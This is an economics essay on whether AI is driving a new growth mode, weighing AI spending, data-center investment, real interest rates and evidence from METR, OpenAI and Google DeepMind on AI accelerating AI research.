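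Spending on AI use rises as a share of GDP when buyers increase the quantity by more than the price falls. This happened in 2024 and 2025, as the share rose from about 0.07% in 2023 to 0.36% in 2025. It has probably continued to rise. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 and that its spending was growing fourfold a year, although some of that goes to research. A rising share is better evidence for a new growth mode than a falling price is. Still, computers' share of business income also rose during the dot-com boom, to about 4.3%, and then fell.

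### Why productivity statistics may show less

If AI use kept growing at its recent pace, it would have been about 0.8% of GDP in 2026. With a 94% fall in price, the formula implies that AI would have added more than two percentage points to growth. Nonfarm business output grew by 2.3% over the year to the third quarter, so the rest of the economy could have contributed almost nothing. Either the statistics miss a great deal, or AI is contributing much less than the formula implies.

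The most likely explanation is that buyers don't value most of the measured improvement. A company that uses AI to summarize emails gains nothing when the model gets better at physics. Korinek and McKelvey note that people use overpowered models for simple tasks and use AI where it brings only marginal benefits. If AI added half a percentage point to growth in 2026, the price that matters to buyers fell by about 45% a year, close to the historical rate of decline in computing prices.

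Official price indexes could understate the gain, since statistical agencies adjust cautiously for quality. In fast-moving technology industries, they treat a price fall of 20% to 30% a year as an outlier. If households buy a quarter of AI use, or 0.09% of GDP in 2025, and the official price index for it falls by 25% instead of 94%, the statistics would miss about 0.2 percentage points of growth. Economists have found similar errors in the statistics on the internet and digital services, but these were too small to explain the slowdown in productivity.

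US GDP also misses some gains. When a foreign company uses a model running in a US data center, US GDP includes the payment, but any increase in the company's output counts toward another country's GDP. And when someone uses a free chatbot to plan a holiday or fill in a tax form, GDP doesn't count the time saved.

### Intermediate inputs

GDP includes the value of AI even when businesses buy it as an intermediate input, something they use up in making other products. Some claim that AI disappears from GDP because businesses buy most of it this way, and GDP counts only final products to avoid counting the same value twice. But the price of a final product includes the value of its inputs. If a consulting firm buys $10 of AI services and sells a report for $100, GDP rises by $100, of which $90 is value added at the consulting firm and $10 is value added at the AI company and its suppliers.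 Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) points out that AI bought and sold in the market is clearly part of GDP.

The same holds for growth in real terms. Suppose AI becomes 16 times cheaper and the consulting firm's staff can produce 105 reports in the time that 100 used to take. If the reports are of the same quality, real GDP from consulting rises by 5%, even if statisticians miss the fall in the price of AI. Their error would understate the AI company's output, but it would also understate the consulting firm's purchases and so overstate its value added by the same amount, which leaves total GDP correct.

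Conservative deflators for AI can therefore distort GDP only where AI is a final product, such as a household subscription, an export or software that counts as investment. When businesses use up AI in production, GDP could miss the gain only if statisticians also mismeasured what those businesses sell, which is a real possibility in fields like law and medicine, where quality is hard to measure. Korinek and McKelvey don't think mismeasurement of AI is large enough yet to change the headline figures much. They are concerned about the future, because the gains from earlier digital technologies had to pass through human work, and the gains from AI might not.

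### Spending that replaces wages

If AI begins to replace workers broadly, its price may fall more slowly, because buyers would compare it with a worker's wage instead of the price of last year's model. In the worked example, checking and redoing the model's work costs $105, so a firm that would otherwise pay a worker $200 could pay up to $95 to run a model that now costs $8. If computing were scarce, its owners could raise the price almost twelvefold and still find customers. A slower fall in price would therefore be weak evidence against a new growth mode.

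A more informative sign is what firms stop buying when they buy AI. A law firm that gives its lawyers an AI tool and keeps all of them spends more on AI without spending less on wages, much as firms did with computers. In the worked example, by contrast, $8 of AI spending replaces $95 of wages. If all AI use in 2025 had replaced wages at that ratio, it would have freed workers whose pay amounted to about 4% of GDP. Those workers would have been either out of work or producing something else, but US hours and output show little sign of a change that large. Most AI spending so far probably adds to what workers do, pays for work that nobody did before, or replaces much less in wages per dollar than in the example.

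At its recent growth rate, spending on AI use would pass 4% of GDP during 2028, roughly the share that computers reached at their peak. A technology boom could raise spending to that level. Growth well beyond 4% would be much harder to explain as a boom if effective costs were falling at the same time and the industries buying the most AI were cutting their payrolls without cutting output.

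## Capital, investment and interest rates

Before machines can do most of an economy's work, someone has to build and pay for them. Investment and interest rates could therefore reveal a new growth mode before output does. Both have risen sharply in the United States, but a technology boom could also have raised them this much.

### Capital in a fast-growing economy

The capital-output ratio is the value of a country's capital divided by a year's output. Suppose people save and invest a fraction $s$ of output each year and a fraction $\delta$ of the capital wears out. Capital then grows at the rate $sY/K - \delta$. For the ratio to stay constant, capital has to grow at the same rate as output, $g$. Setting the two rates equal and rearranging gives

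$$\frac{K}{Y} = \frac{s}{g + \delta}$$

| Output growth | Saving 20%, depreciation 5% | Saving 40%, depreciation 5% | Saving 20%, depreciation 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.9 | 5.7 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

The ratio of capital to output is low in a fast-growing economy because most of the capital was built when output was much smaller. An economy growing by 20% a year would have to save 71% of its output to keep the ratio at 2.9.

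A modest fall in the ratio of capital to output is hard to interpret. If growth rises from 2% to 3%, the ratio falls from 2.9 to 2.5. It falls by the same amount if growth stays at 2% and depreciation rises from 5% to 6%, which could happen if firms bought more computer chips and fewer buildings.

The formula also gives only the level at which the ratio settles. If investment jumps from 20% to 25% of output while output still grows by 2%, capital grows by 3.75% in the first year and the ratio rises slightly. If output growth then climbs to 10%, the ratio starts to fall by about 6% a year. The ratio could therefore rise before it falls in an economy entering a new growth mode.

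### Why economists disagree about the direction

Nordhaus expects the ratio of capital to output to rise at an accelerating rate as a new growth mode approaches. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab leaves the ratio out of its tracker because the direction is ambiguous. The ratio might rise at first if some kinds of capital multiply before automation is extensive enough to raise output much, but it would eventually be pushed down as each unit of capital produced more and more output.

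Much of the disagreement comes from how one counts capital. Nordhaus uses efficiency units, so a computer that does twice the work counts as two computers. His capital-output ratio is $AK/Y$, where $A$ is the work each machine does. A ratio at current prices divides the cost of replacing the capital today by the value of today's output. In his model, a machine costs the same amount of output however good it becomes, so the current-price ratio is $K/Y$.

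$AK/Y$ and $K/Y$ move in opposite directions in the same simulated economy. With an elasticity of substitution of 1.25, $AK/Y$ varies with the fifth power of capital's share of income, so it rises 32-fold when that share doubles from 40% to 80%. With 10% annual progress, this takes 47 years. $A$ rises about 110-fold over that period, so $K/Y$ falls by about 70%. The real capital stocks in national accounts lie somewhere between the two measures, because statistical agencies adjust for only part of the improvement in quality. The size of their adjustment could determine whether the published real ratio rises or falls.

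AI equipment is also too small a part of all capital to move the total much. Suppose AI investment stayed at 2.4% of GDP, about its 2026 level, and the equipment lost a quarter of its value each year. With 2% growth, the formula gives a stock worth 0.09 years of output, compared with about 2.9 for all capital.

| Ratio to output | Technology boom | New growth mode |
|---|---|---|
| All capital, current prices | Rises slightly during the buildout, then returns to about its old level | May rise during the buildout, then falls by half or more |
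| Information capital, current prices | Rises, then levels off or falls | Rises until information capital is a large part of all capital, then falls along with the total |
| Information capital, efficiency units | Keeps rising, as it has for decades | Rises much faster |

A large fall in the current-price ratio for all capital would be evidence for a new growth mode if people were still investing heavily. But the fall would be a consequence of fast growth, so the acceleration would already be visible in GDP. Data on the pace of investment are available much earlier.

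### The investment boom

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle account for most spending on AI data centers. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) compiles data on their capital spending from company filings and forecasts.

| Year | Capital spending | Relative to US GDP | Relative to US private fixed investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% | 3.3% |
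| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% | 4.3% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% | 7.1% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% | 13.7% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% | 19.2% |

More recent figures suggest that the 2026 forecast was slightly low. The four largest spenders, excluding Oracle, spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in the full year. Adding $65 billion for Oracle brings the total to about $795 billion. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027.

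The percentages are approximate because they compare worldwide spending with the US economy. The spending also includes ordinary business investment. At Amazon, for example, servers and networking made up only about a third of property and equipment at the end of 2025 (Soto, Thieu and Allen 2026, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Federal Reserve research note). But the totals omit smaller data-center companies, which spent about $38 billion in 2025, and some of the capacity the large companies lease.

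The AI investment boom is large by historical standards. By Wachter and Wachter's figures, investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s, and AI investment is passing that level by a wide margin. Telecommunications companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than their customers turned out to need. Wachter and Wachter consider the American railroads the closest precedent. Between 1850 and 1910, while the country built its rail network, output per person rose 2.8-fold. That is 1.7% a year, so an enormous and useful investment program can leave growth near its ordinary modern rate.

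### Why investment raises GDP before productivity

A data center adds to GDP while builders are still working on it, because GDP counts investment as it happens. The effect on growth comes from the increase in investment. If AI investment rises from 1.2% to 2.4% of GDP in a year, it adds about 1.2 percentage points to growth, provided everything is produced domestically. If it then stays at 2.4%, it adds almost nothing to growth the following year.

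Much of the equipment comes from abroad, however. If a company imports $60 of servers and pays American builders $40 to house them, investment rises by $100 but GDP rises by only $40. At that ratio, the 1.2 points would shrink to about 0.5.

Soto and colleagues used public data to estimate the net effect of AI-related investment on US growth. They added up the growth contributions of software, data centers, power facilities and computer equipment, then subtracted the contribution of net imports of computers and parts, excluding an estimate of the share that went to consumers. After this subtraction, AI-related investment still contributed meaningfully to growth from the start of 2025 through the first quarter of 2026. But the net contribution varied a great deal between quarters, and when imports surged, they offset much of the investment's contribution. The estimate is rough because the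 national accounts have no separate category for AI, and the software and power facilities categories include a lot of unrelated spending.

GDP grew 2.2% over the year to the fourth quarter of 2025. Pantheon Macroeconomics, a forecasting firm that Wachter and Wachter cite, attributed about a fifth of that growth, or a little over 0.4 percentage points, to AI investment.

Productivity gains take longer because a half-built data center provides no computing, and once it opens, customers still have to find profitable uses for it. Even then, the servers count as extra capital, so they can raise output per hour without raising total factor productivity. Soto and colleagues found that productivity grew somewhat faster in the industries most exposed to AI, but that the gap with other industries had not clearly widened. They conclude that the economy is still in a buildout phase.

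Investment after the buildout should help distinguish a technology boom from a new growth mode. Wachter and Wachter estimate that AI capital was $620 billion in 2022. At their depreciation rate of 25%, the spending in the table would raise that stock to about $2.2 trillion by the end of 2027, and replacing what wears out would then cost about $540 billion a year. If companies had all the computing they wanted, they could halve their spending without reducing capacity. A technology boom should end in a cut like this, which would drag on GDP growth for a year or two. In a new growth mode, investment should keep growing because the returns from each addition to capacity would fund the next.

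### How much growth the spending implies

Wachter and Wachter also worked backward from the spending to ask how productive AI would have to be to justify it. Their model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Output in each sector $j$ is

$$Y_j = z_j^{2/3} K_j^{1/3}$$

where $z_j$ is productivity. If productivity rises $m$-fold and the required return stays the same, firms want $m$ times as much capital. To build that up from an initial stock $K_0$ and maintain it over the four years from 2024 to 2027, they have to invest a total of

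$$I = K_0\left[(m-1) + \delta + 3\delta m\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is the new capital. The other two are the investment needed to replace capital that wears out, over one year at the old capital stock and three years at the new one. With $K_0$ at $620 billion, depreciation of 25% and total investment of $2,452 billion, $m$ is about 2.7, so firms are spending as though productivity in the AI sector had already risen 2.7-fold.

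The AI sector was only about 3% of output before the jump, so making it 2.7 times as large adds about 5% to GDP. Wachter and Wachter then suppose a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and the same chance in 2030.

| Further jumps | Probability | Extra GDP growth by 2030, in total | AI sector's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5 points | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20 points | 19% |
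| Two | 25% | 58 points | 39% |

Only the 5 points come from the investment data. The higher figures depend on the 50% probabilities, which Wachter and Wachter chose to represent maximum uncertainty. The case with no further jumps is a technology boom, and it is enough to justify all the spending through 2027. So on this model, the investment boom alone gives no reason to expect a new growth mode.

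The model has a higher long-run growth rate, about 7% a year once AI dominates the economy, but this rate is inferred from the stock market. Investors accept a dividend yield of about 1% on American shares, so if they require a real return of 8%, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. That 8% includes an assumed 5-point premium for the risk of holding shares. With a 3-point premium, the same calculation gives growth of less than 5%.

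Even the 5 points might be too high. The model adds the output of the two sectors, so AI services don't lose value as they become abundant. If AI and other inputs are strong complements, the gain to GDP would be smaller. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge this possibility but don't model it separately.

The inference also assumes that firms invest rationally and don't lose money overall. Managers seem to believe the 2.7-fold jump has happened, but they could be wrong, as telecommunications executives were. They could also overbuild even if they judge the technology correctly. If five companies each build enough to win a large part of the same market, their combined capacity will exceed what the market can use. If a third of the spending turned out to be surplus, the implied jump would be 1.9-fold and the gain in GDP about 3%.

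Wachter and Wachter respond to the race argument by repeating the calculation for each company as if it alone would survive. The implied jump ranges from 2.0-fold at Amazon to 6.1-fold at Oracle, so competition doesn't remove the need for large gains. But all five companies could still be too optimistic. The opposite error is also possible, since cautious managers, or firms protecting a monopoly, might invest too little. In the middle of a boom, I expect optimism and rivalry to matter more.

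Recent company results are mixed. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on third-quarter earnings, gives annual revenue growth of 39% for Amazon's cloud business, 48% for Microsoft's and 103% for Google's. This growth suggests that their capacity is being used. But Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more on capital in the quarter than they generated in cash from their operations. The rating agency S&P Global expects six of the biggest spenders to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, and it lists overcapacity among the risks. Some of the demand also comes from AI developers whose revenue does not yet justify their plans. Wachter and Wachter's estimate of Amazon's spending in 2027 rests partly on the company's commitments to supply OpenAI and Anthropic.

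### Why expected explosive growth should raise interest rates

Interest rates reflect the expectations of savers and borrowers, a much larger group than the few companies whose expectations show up in investment. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people who expect to be much richer soon would save less and borrow more, because an extra dollar is worth less to them later than it is now. The real interest rate, the rate after inflation, would then have to rise until enough people were willing to lend.

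In the simplest model,

$$r = \rho + \theta g$$

where $r$ is the real interest rate, $\rho$ is people's impatience, $g$ is the expected growth of consumption and $\theta$ is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With $\rho$ at 1% and $\theta$ at 1, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%. Growth of 30% gives 31%.

The return on capital should also rise, as the Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes. If capital earns a third of income, its return after depreciation is $\frac{1}{3}(Y/K) - \delta$. With the 20% saving rate and 5% depreciation used earlier, that is about 7% a year at 2% growth and 20% at 10% growth. Safe bonds would have to yield more to attract investors who could earn such returns on capital.

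If investors expected human extinction, real interest rates would also rise, because nobody would need savings afterward. High real rates would therefore not show whether investors expected extinction or faster growth. Chow and colleagues treat this as an advantage for forecasting when powerful AI will arrive, but it is a drawback for forecasting growth.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish support the link between growth and interest rates with data on inflation-linked bonds from four countries and long-term inflation forecasts for 89. Higher expected growth went with higher long-term real rates. These data cover ordinary variation in growth, so applying the result to 30% growth means extrapolating far beyond them. In an earlier online post, they pointed out that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They argued that either investors thought transformative AI was unlikely for decades or the market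 was badly wrong.

Low interest rates are less decisive evidence if investors are unsure whether growth will accelerate. Suppose, in the simple model above, that investors holding a ten-year bond see some chance that consumption will grow by 2% a year for five years and then by 30% a year for the next five, and that otherwise it will grow by 2% a year throughout.

| Chance of explosive growth | Ten-year real interest rate |
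|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 7.7% |
| 100% | 17.0% |

A 10% chance of explosive growth adds less than a percentage point to a bond's yield, because the bond's price is an average over possible futures and most of it comes from the future with ordinary growth. Investors could therefore take explosive growth quite seriously without pushing interest rates outside their normal range.

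Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect on interest rates depends on the kind of economic growth. If growth only meant more of the goods people already buy, extra income would quickly lose value. But if AI produced, say, treatments that added decades of healthy life, people might want to save for them, and interest rates would rise less.

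### Real yields in 2026

The US government sells bonds whose payments rise with inflation, so their yields measure real interest rates directly. The ten-year real yield averaged 2.18% in June 2026 and 2.78% in October, according to FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). By December 2 it was 2.91%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). The 30-year real yield had passed 3% by August, near its highest since the 2008 financial crisis, according to *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率，全球经济与股市繁荣面临“资本稀缺”考验* (2026), on the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

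If a growing belief in explosive growth had caused the whole rise in the ten-year yield since June, then in the model behind the table above, investors would have raised the probability of explosive growth by about nine percentage points. But AI probably explains much less than the whole rise. The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026) reports that strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent increase in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expected growth. If that fraction applied to the rise since June, the probability would have increased by about two points. Even that is too high if investors expect an ordinary boom, which also raises interest rates.

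ING considers inflation and government deficits the main causes of the rise in ten-year yields. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that most of the rise from late February to September came from real yields, so higher expected inflation alone can't explain much of it. But real yields also rise if investors expect the central bank to raise interest rates to fight inflation.

Heavy borrowing can also raise real yields, because lenders want a higher return to hold more bonds. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026), a Reuters analysis, links the highest real yields in over a decade to bond sales by both AI companies and governments. Companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued nearly $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, according to 金融界, while the expected US deficit for the year was $1.9 trillion, or about 6% of GDP. On an annual basis, the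 government was borrowing roughly five times as much as the companies.

In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (2026), the economist Robin Brooks uses US saving and investment data to argue that the deficit is mostly to blame for high yields. He adds a test in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026), based on a sharp fall in AI shares in early November, when investors worried about tighter rules for data centers. If the buildout had been holding yields up, yields should have dropped too, but they hardly moved. One week is a small sample, and other news could have kept yields up. Still, the result fits his view that lenders want compensation for the risk in US public debt.

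### Why yields might not rise even if growth does

Bond yields around the release of new AI models also complicate the theory. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined 30 major releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields, including real ones, fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks. The declines were concentrated around releases that forecasters took as good news about AI progress. If good news about AI raises expected growth and higher expected growth raises yields, yields should have risen.

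Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, question the conventional interpretation that investors lowered their growth forecasts. Faster growth could also make government debt safer, because the economy would grow relative to what the government owes. Wachter and Wachter estimate that this could offset 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of a rise in US yields. If the rise is small, observed yields could fall.

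Uncertainty about the gains also holds down the safe rate. In Wachter and Wachter's model, growth comes in rare, large jumps. Investors want to save less because they expect to be richer on average, but they also want safe assets for years without a jump. If investors are moderately cautious, the risk-free rate rises only from 3.6% without AI to 4.2% when AI makes up the whole economy. Most of the adjustment is in shares, whose required return over safe bonds is about three percentage points higher than without AI. The contrast with Chow and colleagues comes partly from investors' expectations. Growth of more than 30% a year that everyone foresees would raise rates enormously, but uncertain growth averaging 7% need not.

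Real yields that stay near 3% are therefore only weak evidence against a new growth mode. A rise to 7% or 8% would be stronger evidence for one, particularly if it also occurred in countries with low public debt. German and British government bond yields rose in 2026, but a fund manager quoted in 金融界 attributes this more to defense, energy security and infrastructure in Europe than to AI. In August, the German government could borrow for ten years at about 3.1%, compared with about 4.75% for the United States. The two countries have different inflation prospects and central banks, but a gap that wide suggests that domestic conditions still strongly affect yields.

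## AI's share of research effort

AI's share of research effort bears on a possible cause of a new growth mode, while fast growth, a collapsing labor share and high real interest rates would be its effects. In the standard theory of research, long-run growth is limited by how fast the number of researchers grows, and AI could remove that limit by doing research itself. Whether this is happening is hard to tell, because official statistics don't separate AI's contribution to research from people's, and the best evidence comes from inside a few AI companies.

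### How research produces growth

Economists describe research with an idea production function. In the form that Charles Jones introduced in 1995, it is

$$\dot{A} = R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the stock of ideas, $\dot{A}$ is the number of new ideas per year and $R$ is research effort. The exponent $\lambda$ is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work. If $\beta$ is positive, ideas get harder to find as the stock grows, and the stock can keep growing at a constant rate only if effort grows too:

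$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_R$$

The ratio $\lambda/\beta$ is the return to research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep progress steady. Nicholas Bloom and his coauthors found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

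If the return to research is one third, research effort growing by 3% a year supports 1% annual growth in ideas, close to recent growth in US total factor productivity. If the number of researchers stopped growing, growth in ideas would slowly fade. The number of researchers can't grow faster than the population forever, but companies can buy or build AI systems as fast as they can pay for them. Using those systems for research could start Davidson's feedback loop between ideas and output.

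Machines that replaced workers in production could cause a new growth mode even if AI did no research. Research done by AI may not be enough to cause one. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automated research might accelerate growth if many AI systems can usefully work in parallel, but that growth could stay bounded if the research process has limits of its own.

### Growth in research effort

Research uses people ($L$), computing for experiments ($E$) and computing that runs AI systems as researchers ($K$). Growth in total effort is the average of their growth rates, weighted by each input's share of spending, $S$:

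$$g_R = S_L\,g_L + S_E\,g_E + S_K\,g_K$$

AI can account for most of the growth in research effort even when it is a small share of spending. In an example that leaves out experiments, the number of researchers grows by 3% a year and AI input by 100%. If AI is 2% of spending, effort grows by 0.98 × 3% + 0.02 × 100%, or about 5%. If AI is 10% of spending, effort grows by about 13%. Calculating with logarithms suits such large changes better and gives about 4% and 10%.

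Research effort could accelerate long before GDP does, because productivity would respond slowly. With $\lambda$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 3, if effort grew by 13% a year, ideas would eventually grow by about 4% a year. But if ideas were growing by 1% a year at the start, they would be growing by only 1.6% after five years, and the rate would take about eight years to double.

A technology boom would also raise AI's share of research spending for a while. If growth in AI input then slowed to 3% a year, total research effort would go back to growing by 3% a year, however large AI's share had become. In a new growth mode driven by research, AI input would keep growing quickly, so AI's share would keep rising and total effort would grow faster and faster.

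### Spending, tasks and discoveries

The formula uses the share of spending because a laboratory that spends well moves money toward whatever yields more progress per dollar, until the last dollar spent on each input yields the same amount. At that point, a 1% increase in the quantity of an input that accounts for 10% of spending raises research effort by about 0.1%. If managers misjudge what AI is worth, its share of spending will misstate its contribution to research effort.

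AI's share of research tasks can be far higher than its share of research spending. A laboratory might spend $90 on people for every $10 on AI while AI does half of its tasks, because AI tends to take over the work it can do cheaply. As in the rest of the economy, a few essential tasks left to people could still slow research overall.

AI's share of discoveries is harder to define. Suppose a researcher picks a question, an AI agent runs 500 experiments, and the researcher notices an odd result. Someone could credit either with the discovery. A simple count would also give a small saving in computing time the same weight as a new way of training models.

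AI may no longer be a small share of research spending at the leading laboratories. According to OpenAI's November figures, its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. If running the models costs half the list price, a researcher costs $2,000 a day, and experiments cost twice as much as people and AI together, then AI would be about an eighth of research spending. Each of those three assumptions could be far off, and the heaviest users raise the average far above the median.

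The share is surely much lower in the wider economy. Companies and households worldwide used about $110 billion of AI computing in 2025. If a tenth of that had gone to research in the United States, it would have made up about 1% of the country's research spending, which is roughly $1 trillion a year.

### When AI research would sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues use the idea production function to ask whether progress in AI could keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stayed fixed. In their version, $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when training a model of a given capability takes half as much computing. More efficient algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more effort improves the algorithms. The acceleration is self-sustaining if

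$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

- The first term is the return to research. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort, so they set this at 1.
- The second term, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, is the proportional gain in research effort from one more unit of AI capability. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.
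- The third term, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, is how much capability responds to algorithms. They estimate it at 6.5, which means that tripling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about seven points.

The product exceeds 1 if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on the index than Claude Opus 4.7.

One estimate puts the actual gain at about 9% per index point. Anthropic's engineers reported that a recent model made them four times as productive, whereas studies of models from early 2025 had found no clear benefit. The index rose by 16 points between those models, and $\ln(4)/16$ is about 0.09. The true average is likely lower, because the fourfold figure is probably too high and people are only one part of research effort. However, the gain per point seems to be rising. If engineers had been only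 1.5 times as productive halfway through, each of the last eight points would have added about 12%.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of algorithmic progress, and the threshold falls as the estimate rises.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain per point needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
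| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a 9% gain would be enough. The calculation is therefore some evidence, but not conclusive evidence, that AI research was not yet sustaining its own acceleration in mid-2026.

A feedback loop can greatly speed up progress without sustaining itself. At 9% per point, the product is about 0.56. A 1% improvement in algorithms then leads to a further 0.56%, then 0.31%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. Progress could settle at more than twice the pace that people and computing would support without AI's help, but it would still slow down if those inputs stopped growing. A doubling in the pace of research due to AI would therefore not show that the pace will keep doubling.

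### Bottlenecks and narrow acceleration

The gain per point could also fall if AI speeds up only some parts of research. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing. If AI cuts the computing needed for one of them to almost nothing, training takes about half as much computing as before, and progress then stalls until someone improves the other process.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to human effort, which cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, diminished much more slowly. A shortage of computing power could be another bottleneck, because researchers have to test new algorithms, often at large scale.

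Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be confined to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. AI might learn fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. A model that was very good at making other models cheaper to train could still do little to help run a hospital or a building site. AI research would then accelerate while the economy had an ordinary technology boom.

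Evidence for broad effects is much weaker than evidence for narrow ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4% over the next three years. Broad effects could still follow narrow ones, for instance if automated researchers found a way for models to learn new jobs from a few examples.

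### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed outside study is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the study, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, and reviewed internal data on models, computing and staffing. They compared the growth of Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

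Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively estimates that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. On those figures, AI's help alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

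Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The benchmarks also consist mostly of well-defined tasks with clear answers, so they measure narrow capabilities better than broad ones. Readers can't check the rest of the argument, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers.

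Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when AI is a plausible cause of progress that is, or that the company expects to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that models from July had crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it might imminently meet the threshold for faster progress. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

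Cotra also points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on the strength of the feedback loop, and a single doubling is weak evidence of that strength. A slowdown in the growth of staff and computing would provide a better test. If models still improved faster and faster, the loop would probably be sustaining itself.

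### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind report

OpenAI measures how much its researchers use AI and how often the AI succeeds. By mid-August 2026, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. The ratio counts only hours, so 3.1 agent workdays may produce less than one workday by a good researcher.

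OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October, agents working without help completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for the systems that serve models.

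The 46% is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, not AI's share of all research. It understates progress if researchers give agents harder work as they improve, and it overstates how much of the job agents can do if researchers give them only tasks they expect to go well. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI system to judge success and left out uncertain cases. It found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, and that high-level planning was a tiny part of what agents did.

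Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and DeepMind's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. But a month later, in an interview reported by The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in DeepMind's recent gains.

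The companies may really differ, since Anthropic's researchers could be using better coding agents. But each company used a different measure. The easiest is the share of code written by AI, and Google's result shows that AI can write most of a laboratory's code without its models improving any faster.

### From more code to more research

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that coding agents alone must have made each researcher more than twice as productive, assuming each line of code is as useful and concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

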